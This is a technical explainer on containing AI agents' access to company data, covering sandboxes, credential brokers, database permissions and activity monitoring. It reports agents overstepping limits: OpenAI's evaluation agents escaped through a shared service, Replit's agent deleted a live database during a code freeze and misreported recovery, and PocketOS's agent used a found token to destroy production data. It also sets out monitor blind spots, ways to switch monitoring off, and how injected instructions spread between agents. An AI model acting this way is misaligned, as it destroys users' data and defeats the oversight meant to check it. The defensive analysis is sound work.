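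OpenAI also expanded its monitoring of the models' written reasoning. It claims that the current monitor would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. This is plausible, but OpenAI made the claim after it knew what to look for. An alert also would have helped only if someone had stopped the agents, and staff had let the evaluation continue after receiving an alert in June.

The agents' persistence matters for ordinary companies too. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Tasks from this group made up 93% of those the agents discussed on the message board. Even in May, an agent that could not open links in a spreadsheet task had tried to get out through Artifactory. A support agent that can't reach a file may also look for another route, so the harness should let it report that it could not finish the task.

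### Rules that depend on earlier actions

A conventional allowlist checks each request separately. For example, it might permit a message to the courier even if the agent has just read 2 million customers' orders. In October 2026, Amazon Web Services (AWS) released a developer preview of Strands Box, an open-source sandbox whose rules can depend on the agent's earlier actions.

Help Net Security's *Strands Box* describes a sandbox that uses Seatbelt to make four checkpoints the only way out. One interprets shell commands, another interprets Python code, the third handles calls to MCP servers and the fourth handles network traffic. Before an action goes ahead, its checkpoint consults a policy engine, which refuses anything that no rule permits.

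All four checkpoints write to the same event history. A rule can therefore block outbound web requests after the agent has read a file from a customer-data folder, whether it used a shell command or a Python script. Another could allow the agent to publish code only after its tests have passed. In AWS's demonstration, an agent may post up to three messages to the chat service Slack in ten minutes. A fourth attempt fails with an error that names the rule, so the agent can wait instead of trying to bypass the limit.

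The retailer could use such a rule to block messages to outside addresses once a task has read customer records. But the support agent may need to read an order and then ask the courier about it. The retailer would have to write an exception for the courier, which would again allow customer data to leave. The event history makes more precise rules possible, but someone still has to decide which sequences of actions are legitimate.

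The history also omits what the agent reads in any folder the user lets it access directly, because the operating system enforces that access and the policy engine receives no record of the reads. A rule against sending data after reading customer files would never take effect for files in that folder. To avoid this, the retailer has to make the agent read customer files through the interpreters.

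*Agent Safety is a Box* (2026), by AWS engineer Marc Brooker, acknowledges the design's main drawback. Strands Box adds interpreters and traffic interceptors to the code that users must trust, and Brooker writes that "bugs could mean bypassed policy". AWS wrote this code in Rust, a programming language that prevents many memory errors, and tested it extensively. Anthropic's experience with its own proxy suggests that Brooker's concern is realistic. The preview also runs only on Macs with Apple silicon, so the retailer could not yet use it on Linux servers.

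### The dispute over whether sandboxing suffices

Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, questions whether sandboxing can contain agents like OpenAI's at all, partly because agents can influence each other through services they are allowed to use. In a passage that Willison (2026) quotes, Green observes that agents in separate sandboxes left instructions in a shared package cache, and these changed what other agents did. He argues that a self-copying attack could spread among personal agents in the same way, through email or shared documents.

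A database could serve as such a channel too. If the retailer's support agent writes notes on orders and a reporting agent later reads them, a malicious instruction can travel from one to the other through permitted queries, without either agent leaving its sandbox. Stricter network rules would help only if they also cut off the notes that the reporting agent needs.

Coder's chief executive takes the opposite position in TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, though he does not respond to Green directly. He argues that poorly built sandboxes are easy to escape and that the incident would have gone very differently with a properly configured one. Coder sells software for running development environments and coding agents, so it stands to gain if companies decide they need better sandboxes.

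Some of the evidence supports him. OpenAI gave many agents the same Artifactory password and let the service connect to the wider internet. Green notes that OpenAI left a weeks-old vulnerability in its Linux kernel unpatched, and agents exploited it on 19 July. These are ordinary mistakes, and correcting them would at least have made the attack harder.

But his description of the incident is partly wrong. He writes that the proxy ran inside the sandbox and calls this a fundamentally weaker boundary. According to OpenAI's report, Artifactory was a shared service outside the agents' containers. The proxy was therefore in the right place, but the sandbox had to rely on its security, which failed.

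He also tries to grade OpenAI's sandbox with the Agent Sandbox Taxonomy, a public scheme that scores seven layers of protection from 0 to 4. He gives the network layer a 2 but notes that it failed. The taxonomy treats data theft as addressed if the file, network and credential layers all score at least 2, so the failed network layer would have met its part of the standard. He admits that the environment mostly can't be scored from public information, which makes his confidence about a better sandbox hard to justify.

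The independent investigation can't fill this gap, because Wijk and colleagues did not assess OpenAI's safeguards or confirm the claims in the company's report. James Mickens, a Harvard computer scientist, told the Harvard Gazette in *When AI goes rogue* (2026) that the companies' accounts of such breaches were plausible but outsiders could not fully verify them.

The incident shows that a permitted service with its own internet access can defeat an otherwise restrictive network policy. Removing that access would have closed the route the agents took, but they might still have found another, since they discovered several previously unknown flaws within weeks. In the security firm's test that Schneier quotes in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* (2026), an ordinary virtual machine was also insufficient against a model with strong hacking skills.

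Most companies probably face a simpler problem. The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, reviewed incidents from 2026 and found that in most of them the agent used network access that someone had given it on purpose or left open by mistake, rather than escaping a sandbox. The retailer can check for access left open by mistake by extending the test script it runs before each task to try a direct connection, a DNS lookup and a request to a site off the allowlist. For access given on purpose, it has to review what each permitted service can do and where that service can connect.

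## Limiting credentials and database permissions

The credential that comes with a request mostly determines what a permitted service will do for an agent. The retailer can keep the credential out of the agent's reach and can also reduce what the credential allows.

### How a credential broker works

Suppose the courier now requires an API key with every request for a delivery date. If the retailer stored the key in the sandbox, a prompt injection could make the agent send it to an attacker, who could use it from anywhere until the retailer replaced it. A credential broker adds the key only after the request has left the sandbox. Adapted to the retailer, the steps in Infisical's *Credential Brokering for AI Agents, Explained* are:

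1. The script sends a request to `api.courier.example` with the placeholder `__courier_key__` where the key belongs.
2. The sandbox's network settings route the request to the broker, an intercepting proxy on a separate machine.
3. The broker identifies the agent, finds the rule for the courier's site and decrypts the real key.
4. The broker replaces the placeholder with the key, forwards the request and returns the courier's response to the script.

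Infisical sells secret-management software and makes a broker called Agent Vault. It lists Anthropic, Vercel, Cloudflare and LangChain as companies with similar designs.

Brokers differ in where they substitute the key. According to Docker's *Manage credentials*, Docker's sandbox replaces custom placeholders only in a request's headers. Agent Vault replaces the placeholder wherever it appears in the request, so it works with more services. If that includes the request body, an agent could post the placeholder as a public comment and the broker would insert the real key, making it public.

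Docker's broker can also fetch a secret by running a program on the host. Docker advises users to keep that program outside any folder the sandbox can write to. Otherwise, an agent could replace it with its own program, which would run on the host.

With SSH, a protocol for secure remote login, a client proves its identity by signing data with a private key. Docker keeps the key on the host and forwards only signature requests from the sandbox. Processes in the sandbox can't copy the key, but Docker's *Isolation layers* notes that any of them can request a signature.

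Placeholders leave the same gap. *SUDP* (Yu, Geng and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes extraction, in which an attacker obtains the secret, from misuse, in which the attacker causes an action the user never authorized. If a customer's message persuades the support agent to cancel someone else's delivery, the broker adds the real key to that request too. None of the four secret managers and credential proxies the paper compared tied an approval to one specific operation.

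Misuse of the key is still easier to contain than theft. An attacker who never obtains the key can use it only through the agent, and the retailer can end that access by disconnecting the agent from the broker.

In the protocol that Yu and colleagues propose, the agent describes an exact operation, the user signs it, and a separate service uses the secret to carry it out. The protocol adds less than a millisecond per call, but the attention it requires from the user is a much greater burden. Nobody could sign 60,000 queries a day, and Anthropic's experience with approval prompts suggests that people would soon stop reading what they sign. The design suits rare, expensive actions such as large refunds.

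*Delegation Without Trust* (2026) replaces the signature with automatic rules. Its broker issues short-lived tokens, and an agent that delegates work cannot pass on more permissions than it has. The broker checks every tool call without consulting a model. In the paper's tests, it blocked four kinds of attack that succeeded without it, including token theft. An attacker who fully controls the agent can still do everything its current token allows, so that token should allow very little.

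Database passwords need a different kind of broker because databases use their own protocols. Docker adds credentials only to web requests and forwards other traffic unchanged. A forum answer about Agent Vault, *Can databases and raw TCP connections work?*, describes the same restriction. hoop.dev sells a gateway that uses PostgreSQL's protocol and holds the database password. The retailer's MCP server already acts as this kind of broker, as long as scripts in the sandbox can't read its configuration file.

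### Limits that the database enforces

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) observes that SQL queries need less sandboxing than Python code, partly because a database can enforce access rights itself. Databases assign these rights to logins, so each agent should have its own login, which also helps investigators trace its queries. Reusing an old login can be dangerous. ITWeb describes an application login that received full control of a database in 2014 because the installer requested it, and still has it. An agent using this login could delete every table.

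In PostgreSQL, a widely used open-source database, the retailer could create a new login that can read orders:

```
CREATE ROLE support_agent LOGIN;
GRANT SELECT ON orders TO support_agent;
```

Without further grants, `support_agent` can't change the `orders` table or read the `payments` table. Other limits narrow its access further.

| Limit | Effect | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only grant | Refuses changes and deletions | Every row of the permitted tables |
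| View | Offers selected columns or rows under a separate name | The full table, if the login also has a grant on it |
| Row-level security | Returns only rows that meet a condition | A wrong value in the condition |
| Column masking | Hides all or part of a value, such as a phone number | Guessing the value through filters, in some engines |
| Statement timeout | Stops a query that runs too long | Many short queries |
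| Row limit | Caps the rows that one query returns | Many small queries |
| Read replica | Runs queries on a copy, so that heavy ones don't slow the shop | The same data, in the copy |

Some of these limits are only default settings. The retailer can give `support_agent` a two-second timeout and make its transactions read-only by default, but in PostgreSQL any session can override either setting with a single statement. If the agent writes its own SQL, the MCP server should therefore cancel slow queries itself, and the retailer should use grants to prevent changes, because a login can't grant itself permission to write.

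PostgreSQL can't limit how many rows a login's queries return, so the MCP server has to enforce that limit too. Even with a limit of 100 rows per query, an attacker could copy 2 million orders in 20,000 queries, and the support agent sends 60,000 queries on an ordinary day. A row limit therefore reduces the damage from one careless query but does little to stop an attacker who spreads the copying over many queries.

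### A row-level policy for the support agent

Unlike an ordinary grant on `orders`, row-level security can limit each task to one customer:

```
ALTER TABLE orders ENABLE ROW LEVEL SECURITY;

CREATE POLICY one_customer ON orders
  FOR SELECT TO support_agent
  USING (customer_id =
         current_setting('app.customer_id')::bigint);
```

The policy lets `support_agent` read a row only if the row's customer number equals `app.customer_id`, a value attached to the database connection. The MCP server sets this value before it runs the agent's query. Here the agent asks for every customer's orders:

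```
BEGIN;
SET LOCAL app.customer_id = '48213';
SELECT order_id, status FROM orders;
COMMIT;
```

The engine adds the policy's condition to the query and returns only customer 48213's orders, perhaps three rows out of millions. A query for customer 48214 returns nothing. If a bug leaves the value unset, the query fails. `SET LOCAL` lasts only until `COMMIT`, so the value doesn't carry over when the connection pool gives the connection to another task.

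The engine doesn't report that it has left rows out. An agent that counts the orders gets three and may tell someone that the retailer has only three orders. The tool's description should therefore say that results cover only one customer.

PostgreSQL exempts administrators and, by default, the table's owner from row-level security policies. The account in the Supabase demonstration was exempt, so no policy could have limited it. Views can also bypass these policies. By default, a view reads the table with the permissions of the view's owner, so a view that the table's owner created would show the support agent every row.

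The policy also depends on where the customer number comes from. The retailer's sign-in system should send it to the MCP server without passing it through the model. If the model supplied it, a customer could impersonate another by writing "I am customer 48214".

The general tool `run_query` is also risky because any PostgreSQL login can change a value like `app.customer_id`. An agent that writes its own SQL could set it to 48214 and read that customer's orders. The narrow tool `get_orders` avoids this because the agent can't change the tool's SQL. If the retailer needs the general tool, it can store the customer number for each connection in a table that `support_agent` can read but not change, and have the policy look it up there. A separate service with its own login would update the table at the start of each task. If the service missed an update, the next customer's task would read the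 previous customer's orders.

### Prompts, MCP servers and the database engine

The retailer could put the rule "read only the current customer's orders" in the prompt, in the MCP server or in the database engine.

A prompt is the easiest control to change, and it can express rules that permissions can't, such as reading no more orders than the question requires. But if the model breaks a rule in the prompt, the query still runs. *Role-Conditioned Refusals* (2025) cites the OrgAccess benchmark, in which GPT-4.1 struggled to follow several interacting access rules. Current models probably do better, but they still aren't guaranteed to follow the rules.

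An MCP server applies its checks regardless of what the model writes, and those checks can use information about which tool the agent called and for which task. But they cover only the requests that pass through the server, and a check on SQL text works only if the server interprets the text the same way the database engine does. In 2025, security researchers found a way around the "read-only" restriction in a reference MCP server for PostgreSQL. A database login without write permission would have blocked changes despite the bypass.

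The database engine enforces a login's permissions on every statement run under it, including statements sent with a stolen password or by a faulty MCP server. But it can't check why the agent requests a row. If customer 48213 asks about one parcel, the engine can't determine whether the agent needs that customer's orders from five years ago.

Database permissions, statement filtering and instructions to the agent can work together. ITWeb describes an agent that diagnoses faults in SQL Server databases. Its login can only read data and view the server's state, every statement must match an approved list before it reaches the engine, and the agent is instructed to report problems but never fix them. If the model doesn't follow that instruction, the list and the login's permissions still limit what it can do.

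In 2026, Oracle released Deep Data Security, a feature of its AI Database 26ai that enforces the permissions of the person an agent is working for. In Oracle's example, an employee can see only her own personnel record, while her manager can see his team's records except for home addresses and social security numbers. The database applies the same rules whether the manager uses an application or an agent queries the data for him.

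According to DBTA's *Oracle Showcases its Deep Data Security Solution*, Oracle's software can send the user's token to the database with every SQL statement, and the database denies access unless a policy grants it. A user with several roles gets access if any one of them allows it, so an extra role can only widen access.

*Oracle puts database security controls beneath AI agents* (Gayton, 2026) describes a demonstration at an Oracle event in which a hidden instruction got past an application's safeguards and exposed salaries. The same instruction failed once the database enforced access limits. Oracle prepared the demonstration, so it provides little evidence of how the product performs against real attackers. The argument for enforcing limits in the database is still sound, and a correct row-level policy in PostgreSQL would also have protected the salaries.

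Oracle's design still depends on receiving the correct user identity. According to a guide from Oracle's developer team, that identity can come in a token or as application context, a value the application sets. A compromised application could set that value to the wrong user. Even with the correct identity, a prompt injection could make Marvin's agent disclose anything Marvin is allowed to see.

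### The Replit deletion

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was building an application with a coding agent from the development platform Replit. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent deleted a live database with records of more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. This happened during a code freeze, when the agent was supposed to change nothing. SaaStr says that the agent had ignored eleven warnings in capital letters. The agent had direct access to the live data because the development version and the live application shared one database.

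Most details come from Lemkin's own posts. The Stack notes that he did not publish his exact prompts, and doubts that such a young project should be called "production". But Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the agent had deleted production data and called the deletion unacceptable.

The agent told Lemkin that he could not restore the data, although Replit's documentation described a rollback function. He recovered the data anyway. The agent also said it had "panicked", but explanations that a model writes afterwards are weak evidence of what caused its actions. After an incident, people should check recovery options with the platform.

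Replit then separated development and production databases. According to its current documentation, the agent can read production data through a replica but cannot change it. With that arrangement, the agent could not have deleted the live data even if it ignored all eleven warnings.

### The PocketOS deletion

On 24 April 2026, PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental companies, lost its production database. Its founder, Jer Crane, described the incident the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. By his account, the agent was using Claude Opus 4.6 in the code editor Cursor. It was working in staging, a test version of the system, when it encountered credentials that did not match. It tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's systems.

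The agent looked for an API token and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web domains, but it could also delete volumes. One API call removed the volume that held the production database, along with its backups, in nine seconds. The agent's instructions prohibited destructive commands that the user had not requested.

The call went to Railway's API, which deleted the disk that stored the database. Because the call contained no SQL and never reached the database engine, a read-only database login could not have prevented the deletion, and a monitor of SQL statements would have had nothing to record. A sandbox that hid the file containing the token or a network rule that blocked Railway's API could have stopped the agent. A credential broker would have kept the token out of the file, but if its rule allowed requests to the whole API, it would have forwarded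 the deletion request with a valid token.

Crane wrote that every Railway token was "effectively root", meaning it had full control. In Railway's response, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab says that tokens could also be limited to a single workspace or project, but that this one covered the whole account. He concedes that the token creation process did not make the choice obvious. The narrower tokens he describes limit where they work, not which operations they may perform, so Crane's complaint that a token for domains could delete volumes still seems fair.

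By the time Crane published his post, he had restored a three-month-old backup and was helping customers rebuild bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that Railway took two days to recover the data. ITWeb says the restoration took less than an hour once Railway's chief executive became involved.

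Railway keeps disaster backups at another site, whether or not customers set up their own. Its dashboard already delayed volume deletions by 48 hours so that users could undo them, but the API call that the agent used deleted volumes immediately. Railway has since added the same delay, known as soft delete, to the API, and it now also delays the deletion of a volume's backups.

The delay doesn't cover deletions inside the database. In a Railway forum thread, *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a customer who had lost data through an SQL command asked for the same recovery as PocketOS. The reply called the two cases "very different" because the PocketOS agent had deleted a volume through Railway's API.

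The retailer therefore needs backups against both kinds of deletion, and should keep them in a separate account that none of its agents' credentials can reach. A read replica can't replace these backups because it normally copies a deletion within seconds. Restoring a nightly backup could lose up to a day's orders, but PostgreSQL can also archive every change continuously, which lets an administrator restore the database to the moment before the deletion.

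## How database activity monitoring records queries

A backup can restore deleted orders, but it doesn't show which queries read or deleted them. For that, the retailer needs at least the text of every statement, the login that sent it, the time and the number of rows it returned. The text alone doesn't always show how much data a statement returned. Under the row-level policy, `SELECT order_id, status FROM orders` returns customer 48213's three orders, but without the policy it returns every customer's orders.

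### Definition and origins

Mogull's *Understanding and Selecting a Database Activity Monitoring Solution* lists five features that distinguish DAM from ordinary logging. A DAM product independently records all SQL activity, including reads and administrators' statements. It stores its records outside the database, combines records from different makes of database, prevents administrators from tampering with the records, and raises alerts when activity breaks a rule. Five DAM vendors sponsored the paper, though Mogull says he wrote it independently of them.

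Auditors created much of the early demand for database activity monitoring (DAM). The Sarbanes–Oxley Act, a US law on company accounts, led some of them to require a record of all database activity, which DAM could produce with less overhead than the alternatives. Mogull estimated that the market, dominated by startups, was worth about $40 million in 2006. *Understanding and Selecting DAM 2.0* (Lane, 2011) reported annual revenues well above $100 million. By then, large vendors had bought six of the startups.

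In 2009, analysts at the research firm Gartner described database activity monitoring (DAM) as monitoring of privileged users and applications that is independent of the database's own logging. Gartner's glossary entry *Database activity monitoring (DAM)* also includes finding sensitive data and managing vulnerabilities. Many products now also read the database's own log, especially in the cloud, so a buyer can't assume that a product labeled "DAM" is independent of that log.

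### A copy of the network traffic

The oldest method leaves the database alone. A network switch sends a copy of each packet to a collector, which reassembles the packets and interprets the database's protocol. For an unencrypted PostgreSQL connection, the collector recovers the four facts as follows:

1. The MCP server's opening message contains the login, `support_agent`.
2. A later message contains the SQL. If the tool uses parameters, the text has the placeholder `$1`, and a separate message contains the value 48213.
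3. The database returns the rows, followed by a closing message, `SELECT 3`, which gives their number.
4. The collector adds the time from its own clock.

A collector that misses one of these messages has an incomplete record. The retailer's connection pool keeps connections open for hours, so a collector that restarts at noon may be unable to identify the login until the pool reconnects. According to Mogull, some early products copied only the requests, so they had no result sizes. A switch under heavy load may also drop copied packets, and no program resends them because the database has received the originals.

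Encryption is a bigger obstacle. *How the Evolution of Agents has Been Essential for Modern Database Security*, by the DAM vendor Imperva, explains that companies could once upload their server's private key to a DAM product so that it could decrypt the traffic. This worked because, in older forms of encryption, the client sent a secret that the private key could unlock. With Diffie-Hellman key exchange, a copy of the private key no longer helps, because both sides calculate a temporary key that never crosses the network.

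Mogull suggests ending the encryption at a device in front of the database and placing the collector between the two. The collector can then read the traffic, but so can anyone else who can tap the connection there.

Copying network traffic adds no database load, but it can't block a query because the original packets have already gone to the database. It also misses queries from anyone who logs in on the database server itself, so Mogull recommends it only together with a method that records local activity.

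### A sensor on the database host

A sensor is a program that runs on the database server and collects activity there (vendors call it an agent, but it has nothing to do with AI). According to Imperva, the earliest sensors copied network packets, as an external collector does, while later ones loaded code into the kernel and could also record connections that never leave the machine, such as those through Unix sockets.

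On Linux, many sensors now use eBPF, which lets an administrator run small, restricted programs inside the kernel without changing the kernel or the database. As *eBeeMetrics* (2026) explains, the administrator attaches a program to an event, such as a system call, and the kernel runs it whenever that event occurs. The program writes data to a shared buffer, which an ordinary program outside the kernel reads. A DAM sensor would parse the SQL in this outside program, and if the program falls behind and the buffer fills, the sensor loses records.

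A monitor that attaches to system calls can't read queries sent over an encrypted connection, because the sender encrypts each statement before making the system call. *TraceLib* (2026), a tool for testing web applications, reads SQL from system calls and so can't recover the text from connections that use TLS, the standard encryption protocol. The paper suggests that developers turn encryption off during tests, but the retailer can't reasonably do that on a live customer database.

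A sensor can instead attach to functions inside the database process, where it can read the statement after decryption and the result before encryption. eBPF supports this through uprobes, which are hooks in ordinary programs. Imperva also describes extracting the encryption keys from memory but considers reading the plain text more stable. Either way, the sensor depends closely on the operating system, the processor type and the database's internal functions, so the retailer should retest it after every upgrade.

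*A Study of Kernel Telemetry Options for Security-Oriented Provenance* (2026) rates eBPF as the most promising of the capture methods it compares, and the only one that fully meets its criteria for efficiency, visibility and safety. However, eBPF's robustness depends on which kernel interfaces the eBPF programs use.

A stored procedure is code kept inside the database. When a query calls one, a sensor that reads only the connection captures the call but not the statements the procedure runs. A sensor that inspects the engine's memory can capture those statements too, and Mogull lists this as an advantage of local sensors.

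Some sensors can also intervene, for instance by rolling back a transaction, which undoes a deletion but can't retrieve rows the agent has already received. A sensor that only copies data to another program may also react too late, since a short query can finish before the other program has parsed it.

Installing a sensor requires administrator rights on the server, which customers of a managed database don't have because the cloud provider runs the server. Imperva therefore says that server-side sensors are impossible for managed databases and that customers must rely on the native audit trail, which it considers sufficient for many purposes. Containers start and stop too often for anyone to install a sensor in each, but this problem is milder because one sensor on the host can use eBPF to cover all of its containers.

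### A proxy in front of the database

A database proxy accepts the MCP server's connection and opens its own connection to the database. It decrypts each statement, records it and encrypts it again. It can also count the rows in the response. Unlike the web proxy that controls the sandbox's outbound traffic, the database proxy has to interpret the database's protocol.

*Retrofitting Applications with Provenance-Based Security Monitoring* (2016) describes an early research version, a proxy that listens on the database's usual port, extracts each query and parses it to list the tables and columns involved. The proxy also searches the machine's list of active connections to identify the process that opened the connection. The design isolates the parser from the code that forwards traffic, so a statement the parser can't handle doesn't cut the application off from its database.

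A proxy can refuse a statement before the database receives it, which neither a traffic copy nor a log can do. It also works with managed databases. But it records only the connections that pass through it, so it misses administrators who connect directly and jobs that the database runs on its own schedule.

The retailer also comes to depend on the proxy. Varonis' *What is Database Activity Monitoring?* (2025), from another DAM vendor, notes that the operator must decide whether the proxy fails open or closed. If the retailer's proxy fails closed, all support tasks stop. Failing open requires a direct route to the database, which an attacker with a stolen password could use even while the proxy works. For an agent that reads customer data, failing closed with a second proxy on standby seems the better choice.

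Maintaining a cluster of proxies in front of a managed database takes work, which Imperva finds ironic for customers who chose the managed database to avoid maintenance.

### The native audit log and pgAudit

The database engine decrypts every statement, runs it and counts the rows, so it already has all four facts. Its native audit log can also cover local connections and the statements inside stored procedures. A DAM product can collect this log from outside, which Mogull calls remote monitoring. This usually requires an administrative login to the database, which the retailer has to protect.

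PostgreSQL can log every statement without extra software, but this log records what the client requested rather than everything the engine did. *Open Source PostgreSQL Audit Logging*, the documentation for the widely used pgAudit extension, gives the example of a code block that joins the text fragments `import` and `ant_table` and creates a table with the resulting name. A search of the ordinary log for `important_table` finds nothing, but pgAudit records both the block and the `CREATE TABLE` statement it ran, with the table's full name. An agent that writes its own SQL could build a table name in the same way.

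pgAudit logs nothing until a superuser, an administrator with unrestricted rights, selects which classes of statement to record. Parameter values and row counts are off by default too. For the support agent, the retailer could use these settings:

```
ALTER ROLE support_agent SET pgaudit.log = 'all';
ALTER ROLE support_agent SET pgaudit.log_relation = on;
ALTER ROLE support_agent SET pgaudit.log_parameter = on;
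ALTER ROLE support_agent SET pgaudit.log_rows = on;
```

A call to `get_orders` would then produce an entry roughly like this one, which normally fills a single line:

```
AUDIT: SESSION,3,1,READ,SELECT,TABLE,public.orders,
"SELECT order_id, status, shipped_on FROM orders
 WHERE customer_id = $1",48213,3
```

The last two values are the customer number and the row count. The login and time come from PostgreSQL's general logging settings, which put them at the start of the line. Without `log_parameter`, the entry would contain `$1` but not 48213, so an investigator couldn't tell whose orders the agent had read. This setting matters more for the narrow tool than for `run_query`, because the narrow tool's SQL never contains the customer number.

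The class `all` includes `SET` statements, so if an agent with the general tool used one to change `app.customer_id` to another customer's number, the log would record the change.

pgAudit has gaps of its own. It can't reliably audit superusers, and it skips statements that follow an error in the same transaction. PostgreSQL's standard log records those statements as errors, so an investigator looking for refused requests needs the standard entries as well. pgAudit can also log by table instead of by statement, but then an administrator must add each new table to the list.

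The log also covers only SQL. Google Cloud's *Audit for PostgreSQL using pgAudit* refers readers to the separate Cloud Audit Logs for administrative and maintenance operations on a managed PostgreSQL server. Only a log of such operations could have recorded the API call in the PocketOS deletion.

### Amazon Aurora's activity streams

Amazon Aurora is a managed database that comes in versions compatible with PostgreSQL and MySQL. Its customers can't install a sensor on the server, but they can have Aurora send its activity records elsewhere. AWS's *Monitoring Amazon Aurora with Database Activity Streams* describes how this works:

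1. An administrator starts the stream for a whole cluster, which is a group of database servers that share the same data.
2. Aurora encrypts a record of each activity and sends it to Kinesis, Amazon's service for data streams, in near real time.
3. Another program reads the stream, decrypts the records and stores or analyses them. This can be a DAM product such as IBM's Guardium.

Database administrators have no access to the collection, transmission or storage of the records. Aurora keeps them in Kinesis for only 24 hours, so if the program that reads them stops on Friday evening and nobody restarts it until Monday, the retailer loses most of the weekend's records.

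Each record contains the SQL text, the login, the start and end times and, for ordinary queries, the row count. According to AWS's *Monitoring database activity streams*, the stream also covers statements inside stored procedures. AWS's *databaseActivityEventList JSON array for database activity streams* states that records include parameter values in Aurora PostgreSQL but not in Aurora MySQL. Aurora MySQL also gives a row count of 0 for every insertion or update, so the count doesn't show how many orders an agent changed.

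The retailer has to choose between two recording modes. In asynchronous mode, the database session continues as soon as it has created a record, and Aurora saves the record in the background. If saving fails, AWS sends notices marking the start and end of the period in which records may be missing. In synchronous mode, which only the PostgreSQL version offers, the session waits until Aurora has safely stored the record. This makes queries slower but puts fewer records at risk of being lost.

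*Analyzing the Impact of GDPR on Storage Systems* (2019) found that the data store Redis kept only about 5% of its normal throughput when it wrote every log entry to disk before continuing. When it wrote to disk once a second, it kept about 30%, but a crash could lose up to a second of entries. Waiting for the disk would slow most SQL queries proportionally less, because Redis operations are extremely short.

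The delay from synchronous mode would matter little for the support agent, since a customer already waits much longer for the model's reply. But the mode applies to the whole cluster, so it would also slow down the shop's checkout. The retailer could avoid this by giving the agent a separate cluster with a copy of the orders.

Synchronous mode doesn't guarantee a complete record either. If Aurora can't store a record, the session continues and AWS sends a notice that records may be missing. Because recording fails open in both modes, a company that must never answer an unrecorded query needs another control, such as a proxy that blocks queries it can't record.

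### Blind spots and off switches

No capture point covers everything. In the table, "cloud stream" refers to Aurora's.

| Blind spot | Network copy | Host sensor | Proxy | pgAudit | Cloud stream |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypted traffic | Unreadable | Readable inside the database process | Readable after the proxy decrypts it | Recorded | Recorded |
| Local connections | Missed | Recorded | Missed | Recorded | Recorded |
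| SQL in stored procedures | Only the call | Depends on the sensor | Only the call | Recorded | Recorded |
| Parameter values | Readable | Readable | Readable | Off by default | PostgreSQL version only |
| Lost records | Dropped packets | Full buffer | Full log queue | Full disk | Failed storage, in either mode |
| Direct access to storage | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Managed databases | Rarely possible | Impossible | Possible | Possible where the provider offers it | Built in |

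Direct access to storage means reading or deleting the database's files without sending a query. Someone who copies a backup obtains the orders of all 2 million customers, and none of the five methods records the copying because no query was sent. The retailer needs the storage system's access log to see that the backup was copied.

Combining methods covers some of what each one misses. For example, a proxy could block suspicious queries from the support agent while pgAudit records local connections and stored procedures. The methods also differ in who can turn them off.

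| Capture point | Can it stop a query? | Who can switch it off |
|---|---|---|
| Network copy | No | Network administrators |
| Host sensor | Sometimes | Administrators of the database server |
| Proxy | Yes | Administrators of the proxy |
| pgAudit | No | Database superusers and, on a managed service, some cloud administrators |
| Cloud stream | No | Cloud users with the right to stop the stream or delete the cluster |

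An application that logs in as a superuser could therefore turn off the recording of its own queries. On a managed database, changing one setting in the cloud console may have the same effect. Google Cloud, for example, lets administrators disable pgAudit by changing a flag. For Aurora, AWS's *IAM policy examples for database activity streams* recommends denying database administrators permission to stop the stream, and notes that the stream records such changes. Deleting the cluster also deletes the Kinesis stream and any records that no other program has saved.

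Some gaps in monitoring come from routine maintenance. AWS tells customers to stop the stream before a major upgrade of Aurora PostgreSQL, and they can restart it afterwards. The retailer should keep the agent disconnected until the stream is running again.

### Overhead and log volume

Published measurements of overhead range from about 2% to most of a system's capacity. The tests differ mainly in how much they recorded and whether queries had to wait.

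*Understanding and Benchmarking the Impact of GDPR on Database Systems* (2019) measured a logging overhead of 30% to 40% on PostgreSQL, using a standard benchmark of short reads and writes. Logging adds the most overhead to short operations, relative to their running time. According to IBM's *Performance considerations with auditing*, a query that runs for five minutes typically produces as many audit records as one that takes less than a second, so the overhead depends on the number of queries rather than their length.

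Logging in the background can reduce throughput much less. *Policy-Compliant Cloud Storage Systems* (2026) reports a throughput loss of less than 2% even when its system logged every operation. That test used key-value stores, which retrieve a value by its name and don't run SQL, so the loss may be different in PostgreSQL.

In *syslrn* (2022), an eBPF monitor reduced the number of requests Redis handled per second by 3%, while ordinary logging reduced it by up to 65%. The monitor ran once per request and collected data for detecting anomalies. A DAM sensor that copies and parses complete SQL statements would do more work. Overhead also depends on the number of hooks. *Waiting at the front door* (2026) compared tools that measure network delays and found that one with a few selected hooks used less than 1% of processor time, while another used more than 25% when it attached to every kernel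 function that handles packets.

Vendors' figures deserve more caution. Mogull, in a sponsored paper, puts the impact of leading sensors at no more than 3% to 5%, and adds that this seems to be an arbitrary limit that database administrators accept. Aurva claims in *DAM for the AI Era* that sensors use 5% to 10% of processor time, native logs use 20% to 40%, and proxies add 5 to 10 milliseconds per query. Aurva sells a competing product that it says adds no delay, and it cites no tests for any of these figures. Even if its figure for proxies is right, a proxy would add only 25 to 50 milliseconds to a support task with five queries.

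The volume of the log is easier to estimate. A sample record of a PostgreSQL query in AWS's *Audit log contents and examples for database activity streams* has about 1,000 characters, or 1 kilobyte. At one record per query, the daily totals are:

- **The support agent:** 60,000 queries × 1 KB = 60 MB a day, or about 22 GB a year.
- **A busy database:** 50 million queries × 1 KB = 50 GB a day, or about 18 TB a year.

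These totals are for uncompressed records, and the number of records may be higher. Aurora MySQL writes at least two records for each query. With the row-level policy, the agent's query also comes with `BEGIN`, `SET LOCAL` and `COMMIT`. If each of those produces a record, the agent's total rises to about 240 MB a day. Long queries would increase the total further, but the agent's log would still fit on a laptop.

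Full logging of a busy database can take a lot of storage. DataSunrise, another vendor, warns that on a 5 TB database with many transactions it can produce 150 GB a day and increase disk activity by about 30%. pgAudit's documentation also warns that the log can quickly fill the disk it shares with the operating system.

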